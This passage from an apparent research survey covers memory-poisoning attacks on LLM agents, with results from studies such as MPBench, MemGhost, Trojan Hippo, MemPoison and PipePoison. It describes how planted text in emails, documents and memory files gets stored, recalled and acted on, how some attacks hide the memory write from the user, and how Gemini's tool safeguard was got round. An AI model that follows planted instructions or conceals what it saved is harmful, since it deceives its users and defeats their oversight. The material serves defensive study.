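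These systems did not score candidates by their distance from what was already in the store. With a gate such as SAGE, the store's contents would also affect what gets written, so an attacker who acts early would have an easier time at both stages.

### What a novelty gate protects against

A novelty gate helps unfamiliar claims get in, but it also blocks familiar ones. If a fraudster sends the same false account number in 20 emails, SAGE will probably store it only once. *ER-MIA* (2026) reports that a small number of hostile entries close to clean ones greatly reduced the accuracy of answers, especially in Mem0. SAGE would also drop these entries if they were close enough to the clean ones.

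A novelty gate could also slow the spread of a planted instruction through the memory store. An agent that recalls the instruction and acts on it may save a record of what it did, and that record can repeat the instruction. In Yang and colleagues' tests of A-MEM, such records appeared in 40% of the tasks in which the agent recalled planted content, and in 63% after an optimiser had improved the planted text. They suggest that several matching memories can make an instruction look like an established requirement. A novelty gate would drop some of these copies, although a long note about a new task might differ enough to pass.

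A combined score can stop some attacks that novelty alone would let through. D-MEM's score, for example, filters out messages that are surprising but useless. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer can inspect each factor in A-MAC's score separately. An operator who finds a false entry can then see whether novelty, usefulness or type led to its admission, and adjust that factor.

The agent then has to recall the entry. Passing the gate need not make this harder, since text that is far from everything in the store can still be close to the user's later requests. Suppose a payment request has a similarity of 0.80 to the genuine entry. With a threshold of 0.10 and a large kappa, SAGE stores a false entry directly if its similarity to the genuine one is no more than about 0.75. In terms of angles, the request is 37 degrees from the genuine entry, and the false entry has to be at least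 41 degrees from it. The false entry could lie in the same direction from the genuine entry as the request does, which would put it only 4 or 5 degrees from the request, with a similarity above 0.99.

Even at the strictest threshold of 0.275, the false entry could have a similarity of 0.87 to the request and outrank the genuine one. That similarity is an upper limit, and real sentences about the same account would tend to resemble each other as well as the request. But passing a novelty gate does not guarantee that an entry will be hard to recall. An attacker can also optimise a trigger phrase for recall, independently of its novelty.

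Agents that recall planted text don't always act on it, either. When Yang and colleagues planted text they had not optimised, agents carried out the attacker's goal in about a quarter of the later tasks in which they recalled it, and in 14% with Mem0.

### Whether storing everything would be safer

Without a gate, SAGE could not drop the genuine account number for resembling a false one. The agent would also keep repetitions of sound facts, which may help keep false entries from being retrieved. Suppose a system returns the five entries closest to a request. If the agent has saved the supplier's genuine account number from eight invoices, those entries could fill all five places and leave none for the false number. If a gate has kept only one of the eight, four places remain, and the false number could take one of them.

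Zang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The whole attack succeeded in 34–39% of cases when the system returned only the closest memory, and in 67–73% when it returned five. The comparison is indirect because they varied the number of memories returned, not the number of genuine copies. Still, a gate that removes repeats of sound facts makes a planted entry easier to retrieve.

An attacker could also exploit a memory that stores everything by repeating the false number. Twenty copies of it could fill the five places just as well. The side that repeats itself more benefits, so a long-standing supplier, whose details appear in many genuine documents, is better protected than a new one, whose details appear in very few.

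*Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) gives evidence against keeping all memories in use. Its system scores each memory by whether the recorded action succeeded and whether the agent keeps selecting it. Memories lose value when the agent passes over them, and the system stops offering the agent low-scoring branches. Compared with keeping the agent's whole history in the prompt, the system reduced the success of poisoning attacks and the recall and spread of planted content. It also improved accuracy on a text-only set of research questions by about 10 percentage points on average.

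This doesn't support a novelty gate in particular, because the scores increase with success and use. The experiments also covered memory only within a single task, so they don't show what happens over weeks. But Dao and colleagues' system keeps the low-scoring records and only leaves them out of the prompt. An agent that stored everything and selected at recall wouldn't permanently lose a true correction, and its operator could still look up where a claim came from. It would need a larger store and rely more on the recall stage, which can also fail.

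### An experiment that would measure the added risk

To find out whether favouring novelty makes an agent easier to poison, researchers could run the same attacks on the same store under three rules. The first would keep the most novel candidates, as SAGE does, the second would turn the gate off and choose candidates at random, and the third would reverse the gate and keep the least novel. All three versions must store the same number of entries, because the size of the store affects recall. The researchers could run SAGE first, count how many candidates it kept from each session, and have the other two keep as many. They could add a fourth version that stored everything to test separately whether any selection is worth the risk.

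A language model should extract the candidate facts once, so that every version chooses from the same list. The researchers should also turn off merging for this comparison, because it would mix the gate's effect with that of a model's rewriting. MemoryDojo, which runs agents through up to 60 tasks in a row and compares the memory before and after the planted text arrives, provides much of the rest of the test setup. The researchers should also repeat each run without the planted entry, as Zang and colleagues do, to count how often the agent would have done what the attacker wanted anyway. Zang and colleagues found that this happened in only 0.35% of cases.

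The attacks need to cover the conditions in which the formulas predict trouble:

- The store is empty, or covers other subjects, or already holds the true fact.
- The true fact arrives before the false one, or after it.
- The attacker sends the false claim once, or in many reworded versions.
- The false claim appears alone, or among useful details.

Each false claim should have a true counterpart on the same subject with a similar novelty score. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't distinguish a gate that helps attackers from one that admits more of everything new. They should also use two sets of attack texts, one written without knowledge of the gate and one adapted to each version with equal effort. Adaptation matters because Yang and colleagues' optimiser, which revised texts in a separate test environment, raised the share of affected later tasks from 7.9% to 21.0% for Mem0 and from 21.0%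 to 44.0% for A-MEM.

For each version, the researchers would report how often the agent stored the planted claim, recalled it and acted on it, each as a share of all attempts. They would also report how many true facts and corrections the agent kept, and how well it did its ordinary tasks. The added risk is the rate of harmful actions with the gate on minus the rate with it off. The researchers would need about 1,100 independent runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks in each version should reduce that number, but MemoryDojo's 155 task sequences would probably be too few.

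If the novelty gate raised both storage and harmful actions, the worry about novelty would be correct. If storage stayed the same but harmful actions rose, the more likely cause would be that the gate had kept out sound entries, and the remedy would be to let corrections and repeated confirmations through. If the reversed gate turned out to be the most dangerous of the three, near-copies of the agent's existing beliefs would be a bigger threat than anything new, and a novelty gate would be a partial defence.

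## Attacks that plant memories through documents, email and tools

Nobody has run this experiment, but researchers have attacked many agents that use other methods to decide what to store. In most of the attacks below, the adversary controls only material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The results show how often outside text gets into memory when a language model decides what to keep. The higher that rate is, the less a novelty gate could raise it.

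### Four ways to write a memory

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels, which are the routes by which an agent comes to save something:

- In an explicit write, text in front of the agent tells it to save something, and it does.
- In a policy write, the developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever is relevant or important, and the model judges what qualifies.
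- In a compaction write, the model condenses a long session into a summary and saves it, because the context window is full or the session is ending.
- In a procedure write, the agent turns the steps of a finished task into a reusable set of instructions, often called a skill.

Only the explicit write needs a command. In the other three types of write, the model chooses what to store, so an adversary has to make a claim look worth keeping. A novelty gate is a kind of policy write in which a formula partly or wholly determines what is stored.

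Skills carry a particular risk because the agent follows them step by step. Some agents also revise a skill after using it and treat every step that ran without an error as correct. Dash and colleagues argue that a harmful step could become more entrenched this way, but they give no measurements.

### MPBench

Dash and colleagues tested these channels with MPBench, a set of 3,240 attacks on two personal assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The attacks fall into six classes. An explicit command orders the agent to save something, and a conditional command takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply, such as saying yes to a question. A repeated claim targets the summary that the agent writes during compaction. A plain false fact contains no command. A false precedent is an invented record of an earlier, supposedly successful task that included a harmful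 step. Skill insertion leads the agent through a task so that it writes a harmful step into a skill.

Dash and colleagues' "attack success" rate covers only storage. Their "retrieval success" rate is the share of stored entries that later changed the agent's answer or action. The product of the two, shown under "Both", is the share of all attempts in which the whole attack worked. All figures are percentages.

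| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | Acted on, if stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Acted on, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Repeated claim | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| Plain false fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| False precedent | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
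| Skill insertion | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

On OpenClaw, the agent stored conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the two attacks succeeded about equally often overall. Hermes was far more vulnerable to every class of attack. It saves content more readily, and it compacts its memory at just 2,200 characters. It also puts a copy of its memory into the prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw recalls a memory only when the model searches for it.

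Since both agents used the same model, the gap must come from how their developers built them. But the agents differ in several ways, so the test can't show how much each one matters. The delivery was also somewhat artificial. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers put the hostile text next to the user's request, labelled it as outside material and told the agent not to trust it. A real agent would fetch the text itself, often without such a warning.

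### Repetition as a sign of importance

In the repeated-claim attacks, a document makes the same false claim at least three times in different words, spaced so that no single mention stands out. When the model later summarises the session, the repetition makes the claim look important. Hermes stored these claims more often than claims from any other class of attack. An attacker may also be able to time the summary by sending a text long enough to fill the context window while the claim is still in it.

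This is the reverse of a novelty signal, since SAGE would tend to drop the repeats. But the order of the steps matters. Suppose the fraudster's email mentions the supplier's new account in the greeting, the price list and the closing line. If the system summarises the session before scoring the facts, the repetition gets the account number into the summary, but the gate scores it only once, and it may still be new to the store. A system with both steps could therefore be open to manipulation through both repetition and novelty, although nobody has tested one.

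The evidence that repetition itself causes the storage is indirect, because every attack in this class repeats its claim and Dash and colleagues report no version that states it once. OpenClaw stored plain false facts, which appear only once, far less often than these repeated claims (8.3% against 45.1%), but the false-fact attacks also used a different write channel.

### False facts that fit a vague rule

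In its simplest form, the supplier email contains only a false claim. Dash and colleagues give another example, an office network guide that tells staff to re-enter their passwords at an outside address. A rule to save relevant information would not exclude this guide, because a login procedure is relevant to anyone who uses the network.

Hermes stored such facts in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%. The whole attack worked on OpenClaw in about one in 200 attempts, so a cautious agent can resist it well even without checking whether a claim is true.

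An attack on a novelty gate could work in much the same way, because a plain false fact has to meet a criterion to get into memory. The Hermes result shows that false text can often meet a loose relevance criterion, but the Hermes rate doesn't carry over to a novelty gate, which would use a different criterion.

### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka and colleagues' attack, called sleeper memory poisoning, uses an explicit command. They used an automated search for one instruction pattern that would work with almost any document and any false claim about the user. Their test set has 700 document-claim pairs, and the documents include news articles, legal filings and code. The claim was meant to change how the assistant responds or what it treats as true about the user in 500 pairs, and what an agent does in the other 200.

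The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the planted claim entered memory. In some tests the model saved memories itself, and in others a separate memory manager did.

| Model | Conversation claims: model saves | Conversation claims: manager saves | Action claims: model saves | Action claims: manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
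| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

The 99.8% figure therefore describes storage by one model in the most favourable setting, and it depends on the optimised instruction. An older attack that hides the claim in a fake user review got GPT-5.5 to store it only 4.2% of the time but worked 79% of the time on DeepSeek. Storage also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted claims when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the document format and memory tool of Claude or Gemini.

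The researchers measured recall and later use separately, by placing planted memories among harmless ones and starting a new session. The memory manager returned the planted memory 90–98% of the time when the new request was related to it, and 3–18% of the time when the request was unrelated. Once a planted memory was in the context window, agents acted on it in 60–89% of related tasks, and assistants followed it in 42–85% of related conversations. The 60–89% figure is therefore the rate of use after recall, although the paper's introduction presents it as a recall rate.

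The whole attack chain succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of conversations and 3.0–66.0% of agent tasks when the user's requests were related to the planted memory, and in at most 5% when they were unrelated. The planted memory has to concern something the user will ask about later, which was also the hard part for the fraudster facing a novelty gate.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. The attacks planted a memory 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. These results confirm that the products were vulnerable, but they can't be used to estimate how often an attack would work, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in their tests.

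### Hiding the write from the user

An agent that tells its user what it has saved gives the user a chance to object. If the bookkeeper's agent had mentioned that it was recording a new bank account for the supplier, the fraud might have ended in March. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a stricter test. An attack succeeds only if a single email gets the agent to store a false memory, the agent's reply does not reveal this, and the memory changes what the agent does in a later session.

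MemGhost is a language model trained to write such emails. It learned by trying drafts on an imitation agent and never received feedback from the agents it later attacked. The test emails arrived through a real mail server among harmless messages. In foreground tests, a user asked the agent to check the inbox. The agent checked it on a schedule in background tests. Each figure below is a percentage of all 56 test cases.

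| Model and mode | Stored | Hidden from the user | Changed later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 96.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.4, foreground | 94.6 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, foreground | 51.8 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, background | 94.6 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 78.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, foreground | 98.2 | 21.4 | 85.7 | 21.4 |

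MiniMax-M2.5 revealed most foreground attacks as a side effect of writing out its reasoning where the user could read it. Zhang and colleagues point out that users are less likely to notice these attacks when agents show less of their work.

The training made the attacks far more effective. Five kinds of handwritten injection failed every time on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so resistance to simple attacks is poor evidence that an agent will resist optimised ones.

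When the user asked the agent to list what it had checked and done, full success dropped from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT-5.4 agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but the user could now find out about it.

The rates for later behaviour are probably higher than they would be for false memories in general. Zhang and colleagues put each of 200 candidate false memories directly into the memory of an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. They left out the other 92, which had no effect even once stored.

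### Instructions that wait for a subject

A planted memory can also be an instruction to act when a particular subject comes up. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) attacked an email assistant with a message that planted such an instruction. When the user later brought up a sensitive subject, such as health, taxes or a legal dispute, the assistant was to send the attacker what the user had written.

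They tried four kinds of memory: a list that the model maintains with a tool, a version of Mem0 that still merged and updated its entries, a searchable store of past conversations split into chunks, and as much recent history as fitted in the context window. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after 100 harmless sessions.

| Model | List | Mem0 | Searchable chunks | Recent history |
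|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 80 | 85 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 | 85 | 80 | 60 |
| GPT-5, with attacks made for GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0 | 70 | 35 |

In the study, the attacks succeeded about as often after 100 sessions as at the start, so harmless use alone did not reliably push the planted instruction out of memory. But when Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 sessions into 20 different orders, the attack on the recent-history memory worked every time in 14 of them and much less often in the other six.

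Selective memory is evidently not enough to protect an agent, and a lot depends on which model does the selecting. The searchable chunks and the recent history store conversations without filtering them, while the list and Mem0 are selective. Selection made little difference with Gemini. With GPT-5-mini, the list stopped most attacks, but Mem0 stopped very few.

These results are for an attacker who knows the assistant's instructions, tools and type of memory and tunes the email to them. The GPT-5 row shows how far the success rate can fall when the attacker tunes the email to the wrong model. Each figure is based on only 20 test cases, so a single case changes it by five percentage points.

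### How far one planted text reaches

The MemoryDojo benchmark (Yang et al., November 2026) shows that storage rates are a poor measure of harm. Later effects varied widely even between systems that nearly always stored the planted text. The figures below come from 93 runs, each a sequence of tasks in one area such as banking or travel, with unoptimised attack text.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent recalled the text (%) | Later tasks in which it carried out the attack (%) | Runs with at least one such task (%) |
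|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Memora | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 |
| Letta | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Graphiti | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 |

Planted text can sit in an agent's memory without affecting what the agent does. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph, had saved the hostile text word for word, but its search returned short facts about relations between things, which did not include the text. In Letta, the attack took hold in relatively few runs, but in those it seems to have affected most of the later tasks. Letta keeps a block of core memory in the context window at all times, so the agent can see an entry in that block without searching for it.

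In longer runs that mixed several areas of work, the attack weakened over time in every system except Letta, where it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. When the agents already had about 50 harmless conversations in memory, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. Even a low rate per task can add up over weeks of use. Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, carried out the attack at least once in 45% of runs.

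Optimising the text for its later effects sometimes made it less conspicuous at first. In Graphiti, the agent carried out the attack as soon as it read the text in 4.3% of runs, down from 23.1%, while later effects increased slightly. In Mem0, immediate attacks dropped from 21.0% to 9.7% of runs, and later effects more than doubled. Testing only the session in which the agent reads the text could make the more dangerous version look safer.

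### Memory files in coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex keep much of their memory in plain text files within a project. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once a malicious rule is already in such a file. In early trials, they also tried showing agents hostile outside text to get them to overwrite their own memory files. This did not easily work, and they did not pursue it further or report a success rate.

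That seems to conflict with the high storage rates in other studies. The MemGhost results suggest that optimisation explains the difference, because optimised emails succeeded 71.4% of the time on the same Claude model where handwritten attacks failed completely. An attacker may not need an injection, since developers often copy instruction files from public repositories into their own projects.

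Gadgil and colleagues planted three rules for the agent to follow: add code that prints the user's private login key, install an outdated software package with known security flaws, and recommend a particular credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, but it installed the package in nine of ten trials. GPT-5.5 also never exposed the key, but it installed the package in eight trials and recommended the card in all ten. These stronger models tended to follow the rules that looked most like ordinary preferences or project requirements.

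GPT-5.2 never installed the package itself, but it accepted the rule as legitimate, copied it into a more trusted file and told the user to install the package.

In longer sequences, Opus 4.7 refused to recommend the card and warned the user that the planted rule looked like an injection, but left the user to delete it. The rule was still there at the end of nine out of ten sequences, so a weaker model that opened the same project later could follow it.

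A rule can spread from memory into a project's code. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. Gadgil and colleagues think the code already in the project made the rule look normal in the later sessions. Deleting the rule from the memory file would not have removed that code. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so small differences between models mean little.

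Agents do not always tell the developer about a malicious memory file. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, used memory files with instructions to remove security checks, either presented as good engineering or simply stated as demands. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, which the developer reads. Another agent, OpenCode, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning. Even agents that recognised the file as an attack could still write vulnerable code.

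### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known demonstrations on commercial products come from security researcher Johann Rehberger. Piet and colleagues cite his 2024 work on ChatGPT as evidence, among other demonstrations, that planted memories can leak a user's data. Rehberger then turned to Google's Gemini. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, on the blog Embrace The Red, he describes taking out a subscription in order to change Gemini's saved memories through a document.

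As a safeguard, Gemini already generally would not use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted material. Rehberger had found a way around this kind of restriction earlier, as he reports in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. According to Techzine, the instruction in the hostile text depended on something the user was likely to do anyway, so the tool ran in response to the user's own action. MPBench's conditional commands exploit the same weakness, and OpenClaw stored them more often than any other class. Techzine reports that in the earlier case, Google limited the ways Gemini could leak data but left delayed tool use as it was.

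The OECD incident monitor's entry *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) calls the corruption permanent. This is slightly overstated, because Gemini has a page where users can see what it has saved about them. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini assistants, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. One category was lasting memory poisoning. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that hostile web content could also poison the long-term memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications.

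Dash and colleagues list the Gemini and Bedrock cases as real-world incidents, but both were demonstrations by researchers. They show that the products were vulnerable, not that criminals had exploited them.

Microsoft (2026) found companies using such methods for gain. Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. They had put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Free tools for making such buttons were already available and were marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

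Clicking one of these buttons opens the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. The text therefore reaches the assistant as the user's own request, which gives it more authority than an email or web page that the assistant reads. The prompts also included explicit requests to save information to memory, so they did not need to seem new or surprising.

Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the recommendation or whether anyone received different advice as a result. Its examples of harm, such as a business that loses its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Microsoft also notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

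Gadgil and colleagues describe a more hostile case, which the security company Snyk documented. Attackers published malicious skills on ClawHub, a site where users find add-ons for their agents, and these skills altered the files that hold an agent's memory and personality so that the attack would last. This was a real campaign, but it needed more access than an email gives, because users had to install a skill first.

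## Attacks built to survive selective storage

Many published attacks are designed for memory stores that keep whatever text reaches them. Selective systems such as Mem0 instead extract a few facts from a session, reword them and discard the rest, which makes some of these attacks fail almost completely. Researchers have since designed attacks whose planted text can survive this process. One of the most successful works by making the planted text less similar to ordinary text, and a novelty gate is more likely to admit text that is far from what is already in the store.

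### How extraction and rewording break an attack

Some attacks rely on a trigger, a word or phrase that later makes the agent recall a planted entry. For example, the fraudster's email might pair the false account number with an odd phrase. The fraudster plans to repeat that phrase in a second email, which the agent will read when the bookkeeper pays the invoice.

*MemPoison* (2026), by Hongtao Wang, Se Yang and colleagues, describes three ways a memory system can make such a plan fail. (This is a different paper from the *MemPoison* that tested a filter against unusual entries.) The system may drop the phrase as irrelevant and save only the account number. It may save the phrase and the number as separate entries, so the phrase later retrieves an entry without the number. Or it may reword the phrase, so the second email no longer matches the stored entry.

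Attackers can also weaken their own attack by tuning a text for retrieval. Zang and colleagues ran four existing attacks on four memory systems and compared each text before and after this tuning. The tuning reduced the share of attempts in which the false claim survived being written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. Words that make a text easier to find can crowd out the claim the attacker wants the memory writer to preserve.

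### MINJA and agents that store whole records

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant memories just by asking questions. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that save each question with the reasoning that followed and later look up similar records as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user, and all users share the agent's memory.

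In one test, the attacker tries to make a health-records agent fetch patient B's data when someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks normal questions about patient A but adds a false explanation for looking under patient B. The agent follows the explanation, and the system saves the question with the faulty reasoning. The attacker then asks again with less of the explanation each time, and the agent keeps making the mistake because it retrieves its earlier records as examples. Eventually the store contains ordinary-looking questions about patient A, each with reasoning that leads to patient B. Any question about patient A resembles these records, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the victim's question.

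On average across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of the attacker's questions and 76.8% of the victims' later questions produced the faulty reasoning. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped patients to 98.9% for a shopping agent that used GPT-4o.

These agents were barely selective about what they saved. The health-records agent and a question-answering agent saved every run, and the shopping agent saved every run that completed its task correctly. None extracted facts or reworded what it saved. The 98.2% therefore measures how often the attacker could mislead the agent, not how often planted text gets past a memory writer. The stores also started empty or nearly empty, and the attack does worse in fuller ones.

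### MemPoison against three selective systems

Hongtao Wang and colleagues tested an attack on agents whose memory writer stores only some of what it sees. They built a personal assistant, a medical assistant and a financial assistant, and gave each 2,000 harmless memories. The attacker planted one entry through a single conversational turn. The researchers then asked 100 questions with the trigger added and counted how often the agent gave the attacker's answer.

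They compared plain storage with three selective systems: A-Mem, Mem0 and LangMem, a memory component for the LangChain software framework. The table gives percentage success rates for the personal assistant. AgentPoison is an older attack that tunes a trigger for retrieval and was designed for attackers who can write directly to the store.

| Attack | Plain storage | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
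| AgentPoison | 72 | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| MINJA | 45 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| MemPoison's trigger placed next to the claim | 91 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| MemPoison | 99 | 89 | 83 | 95 |

On the other two assistants, MemPoison succeeded in 77–94% of cases with the selective systems.

Selective storage often defeated the older attacks even when their text was saved. Across the three assistants, LangMem saved both the trigger and the claim from AgentPoison in 46–79% of attempts, but questions containing the trigger retrieved the planted entry at most 2% of the time. Splitting and rewording the text can thus make an attack fail even when its storage rate is high.

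The results for MINJA are less certain than they appear in the table. Zang and colleagues also adapted MINJA to attack Mem0, and their version succeeded in 40–53% of cases, compared with 3–14% in the MemPoison study. They delivered the text through tool results instead of a conversation, used a newer language model, and asked questions about the subject of the planted claim. Either team's adaptation could have helped or hurt the attack, so neither figure shows how well Mem0 resists MINJA in general.

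### Three ideas and what each contributes

MemPoison tailors the planted text to the memory writer. It links the trigger and the false claim in meaning, so that neither makes full sense alone and the memory writer saves them as one fact. It also makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they summarise.

The third idea is to tune the trigger so that texts containing it have similar embeddings, which puts a later question with the trigger near the planted entry. The attacker also keeps these embeddings far from those of ordinary texts, so that ordinary questions don't recall the entry and reveal the attack.

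Hongtao Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated the test on Mem0. The figures are percentages.

| Version | Stored (personal) | Success (personal) | Success (medical) | Success (financial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 98 | 95 | 94 | 91 |
| Trigger and claim not connected | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger not made to look like a name | 88 | 68 | 36 | 62 |
| Texts with the trigger not drawn together | 96 | 54 | 30 | 21 |
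| Texts with the trigger not kept away from ordinary ones | 98 | 75 | 62 | 32 |

The connection in meaning matters most, since nothing worked without it. The two embedding goals barely affected storage but strongly affected whether the agent later recalled the entry.

Triggers of three tokens worked best. A one-token trigger was too weak to control retrieval, and the memory writer reworded triggers of four or five tokens more often. When another language model paraphrased both the candidate memories and the user's questions, the complete MemPoison attack still succeeded in 77–89% of cases, while AgentPoison never succeeded.

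### Plain claims and the choice of selector

The researchers also planted false claims without a trigger. The three selective systems stored these in 87–100% of attempts, so extraction rarely blocked a plain false statement.

None of these claims changed an answer, but this is weak evidence that plain claims are harmless. The test questions came from general datasets with only the trigger added, so the agent probably had no reason to recall an unrelated claim. In the supplier fraud, the agent does have a reason, because a request to pay the supplier already resembles an entry about the supplier's account. A trigger is useful mainly to an attacker who wants to affect questions unrelated to the planted claim.

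Another test suggests that it matters a great deal which component chooses what to save. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions and a separate memory system chose what to save, MemPoison succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes, where the model also makes that choice, Claude stored the planted text in 20% of attempts and the attack succeeded in 12%. For GPT-5.4, the success rate was 85% with the separate memory system and 71% in Hermes. With Qwen3-max and Kimi-k2.5, the attack on Hermes succeeded every time.

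Hongtao Wang and colleagues think that safety training helps a model more when it decides what to store than when it answers from retrieved memories. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because Hermes differs from the other set-up in more than what selects the memories, and the Hermes test used a harmful medical recommendation presented as the user's preference. But if they are right, a developer who replaces the model's judgement with a novelty formula could lose some protection, because the formula doesn't assess whether a statement looks suspicious.

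### Distance from ordinary text and the link to novelty

MemPoison aims to keep planted text away from ordinary text, which is similar to what a novelty gate selects for. The attacker groups a sample of ordinary texts into clusters and penalises a trigger if texts containing it come within a set distance of a cluster's centre.

SAGE's formula shows how distance and novelty are related. For two embeddings of length one, the distance $d$ between them depends only on their cosine similarity:

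$$d^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos)$$

If $d$ is the distance to the nearest stored entry and kappa is large, SAGE's novelty score is approximately

$$\nu \approx \frac{d^2}{4}$$

At a threshold of 0.10, SAGE stores a candidate directly if its distance from the nearest entry is at least about 0.71. When the threshold is at its minimum, a distance of about 0.45 is enough.

None of the three systems used a real novelty gate, so we can only infer that distance would help MemPoison get past one. Removing the distance goal cut success on the personal assistant from 95% to 75%, but Mem0 stored the planted text in 98% of attempts either way. The extra failures all came after storage, when ordinary memories outranked the planted one or the agent didn't follow it. The ablation is therefore evidence that distance helps with recall, and the formula is the only reason to think it would help with storage.

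MemPoison measures distance from cluster centres in the attacker's own sample, while a gate measures distance from entries in the victim's store, so a text can be far from every centre and still be close to a stored entry. The goal also has no effect once a text is beyond the set distance, so it doesn't maximise novelty. Maximising novelty may not be necessary, since SAGE stores most ordinary facts at a threshold of 0.10.

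A planted entry that is unlike the others in the store may also be more likely to survive later updates. In a follow-up test, the researchers had the agent hold 40 rounds of harmless dialogue after the attack while the memory system updated its entries. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time. They explain that updates usually replace similar entries, so a planted entry unlike the others is less likely to be overwritten. The same could happen in SAGE, which merges new text only with entries that resemble it.

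Dong and colleagues found that MINJA's records, by contrast, lie among harmless records in the embedding space, so a simple similarity filter can't separate the two. A novelty gate might drop many of MINJA's records as near-copies of ordinary questions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* points out that an earlier attack, which needs an agent to store the same text hundreds of times, would fail in a system that removes duplicates. MemPoison needs only one entry, so removing duplicates wouldn't stop it.

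A filter that rejects outliers might catch MemPoison, but Hongtao Wang and colleagues tested only paraphrasing and a filter for unnatural wording.

### Tuning the whole chain at once

Zang and colleagues argue that an attacker has to improve three stages together: writing the text to memory, recalling it, and using it. Their September 2026 attack, PipePoison, makes these improvements on local copies of agents and memory systems, without contacting the victim. After each trial, it scores each stage from 0 to 1, finds the one limiting the attack, and revises the text for that stage.

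PipePoison multiplies each stage's shortfall by the scores of the stages before it and improves the stage with the largest result, which isn't always the one with the lowest score. Suppose a text scores 0.6 for writing, 1 for recall and 0.5 for use. The shortfall for writing is 0.4. The shortfall for use is 0.5, but multiplying it by 0.6 and 1 reduces it to 0.3. PipePoison therefore improves the writing first, because a claim that hardly survives storage leaves little to recall or use.

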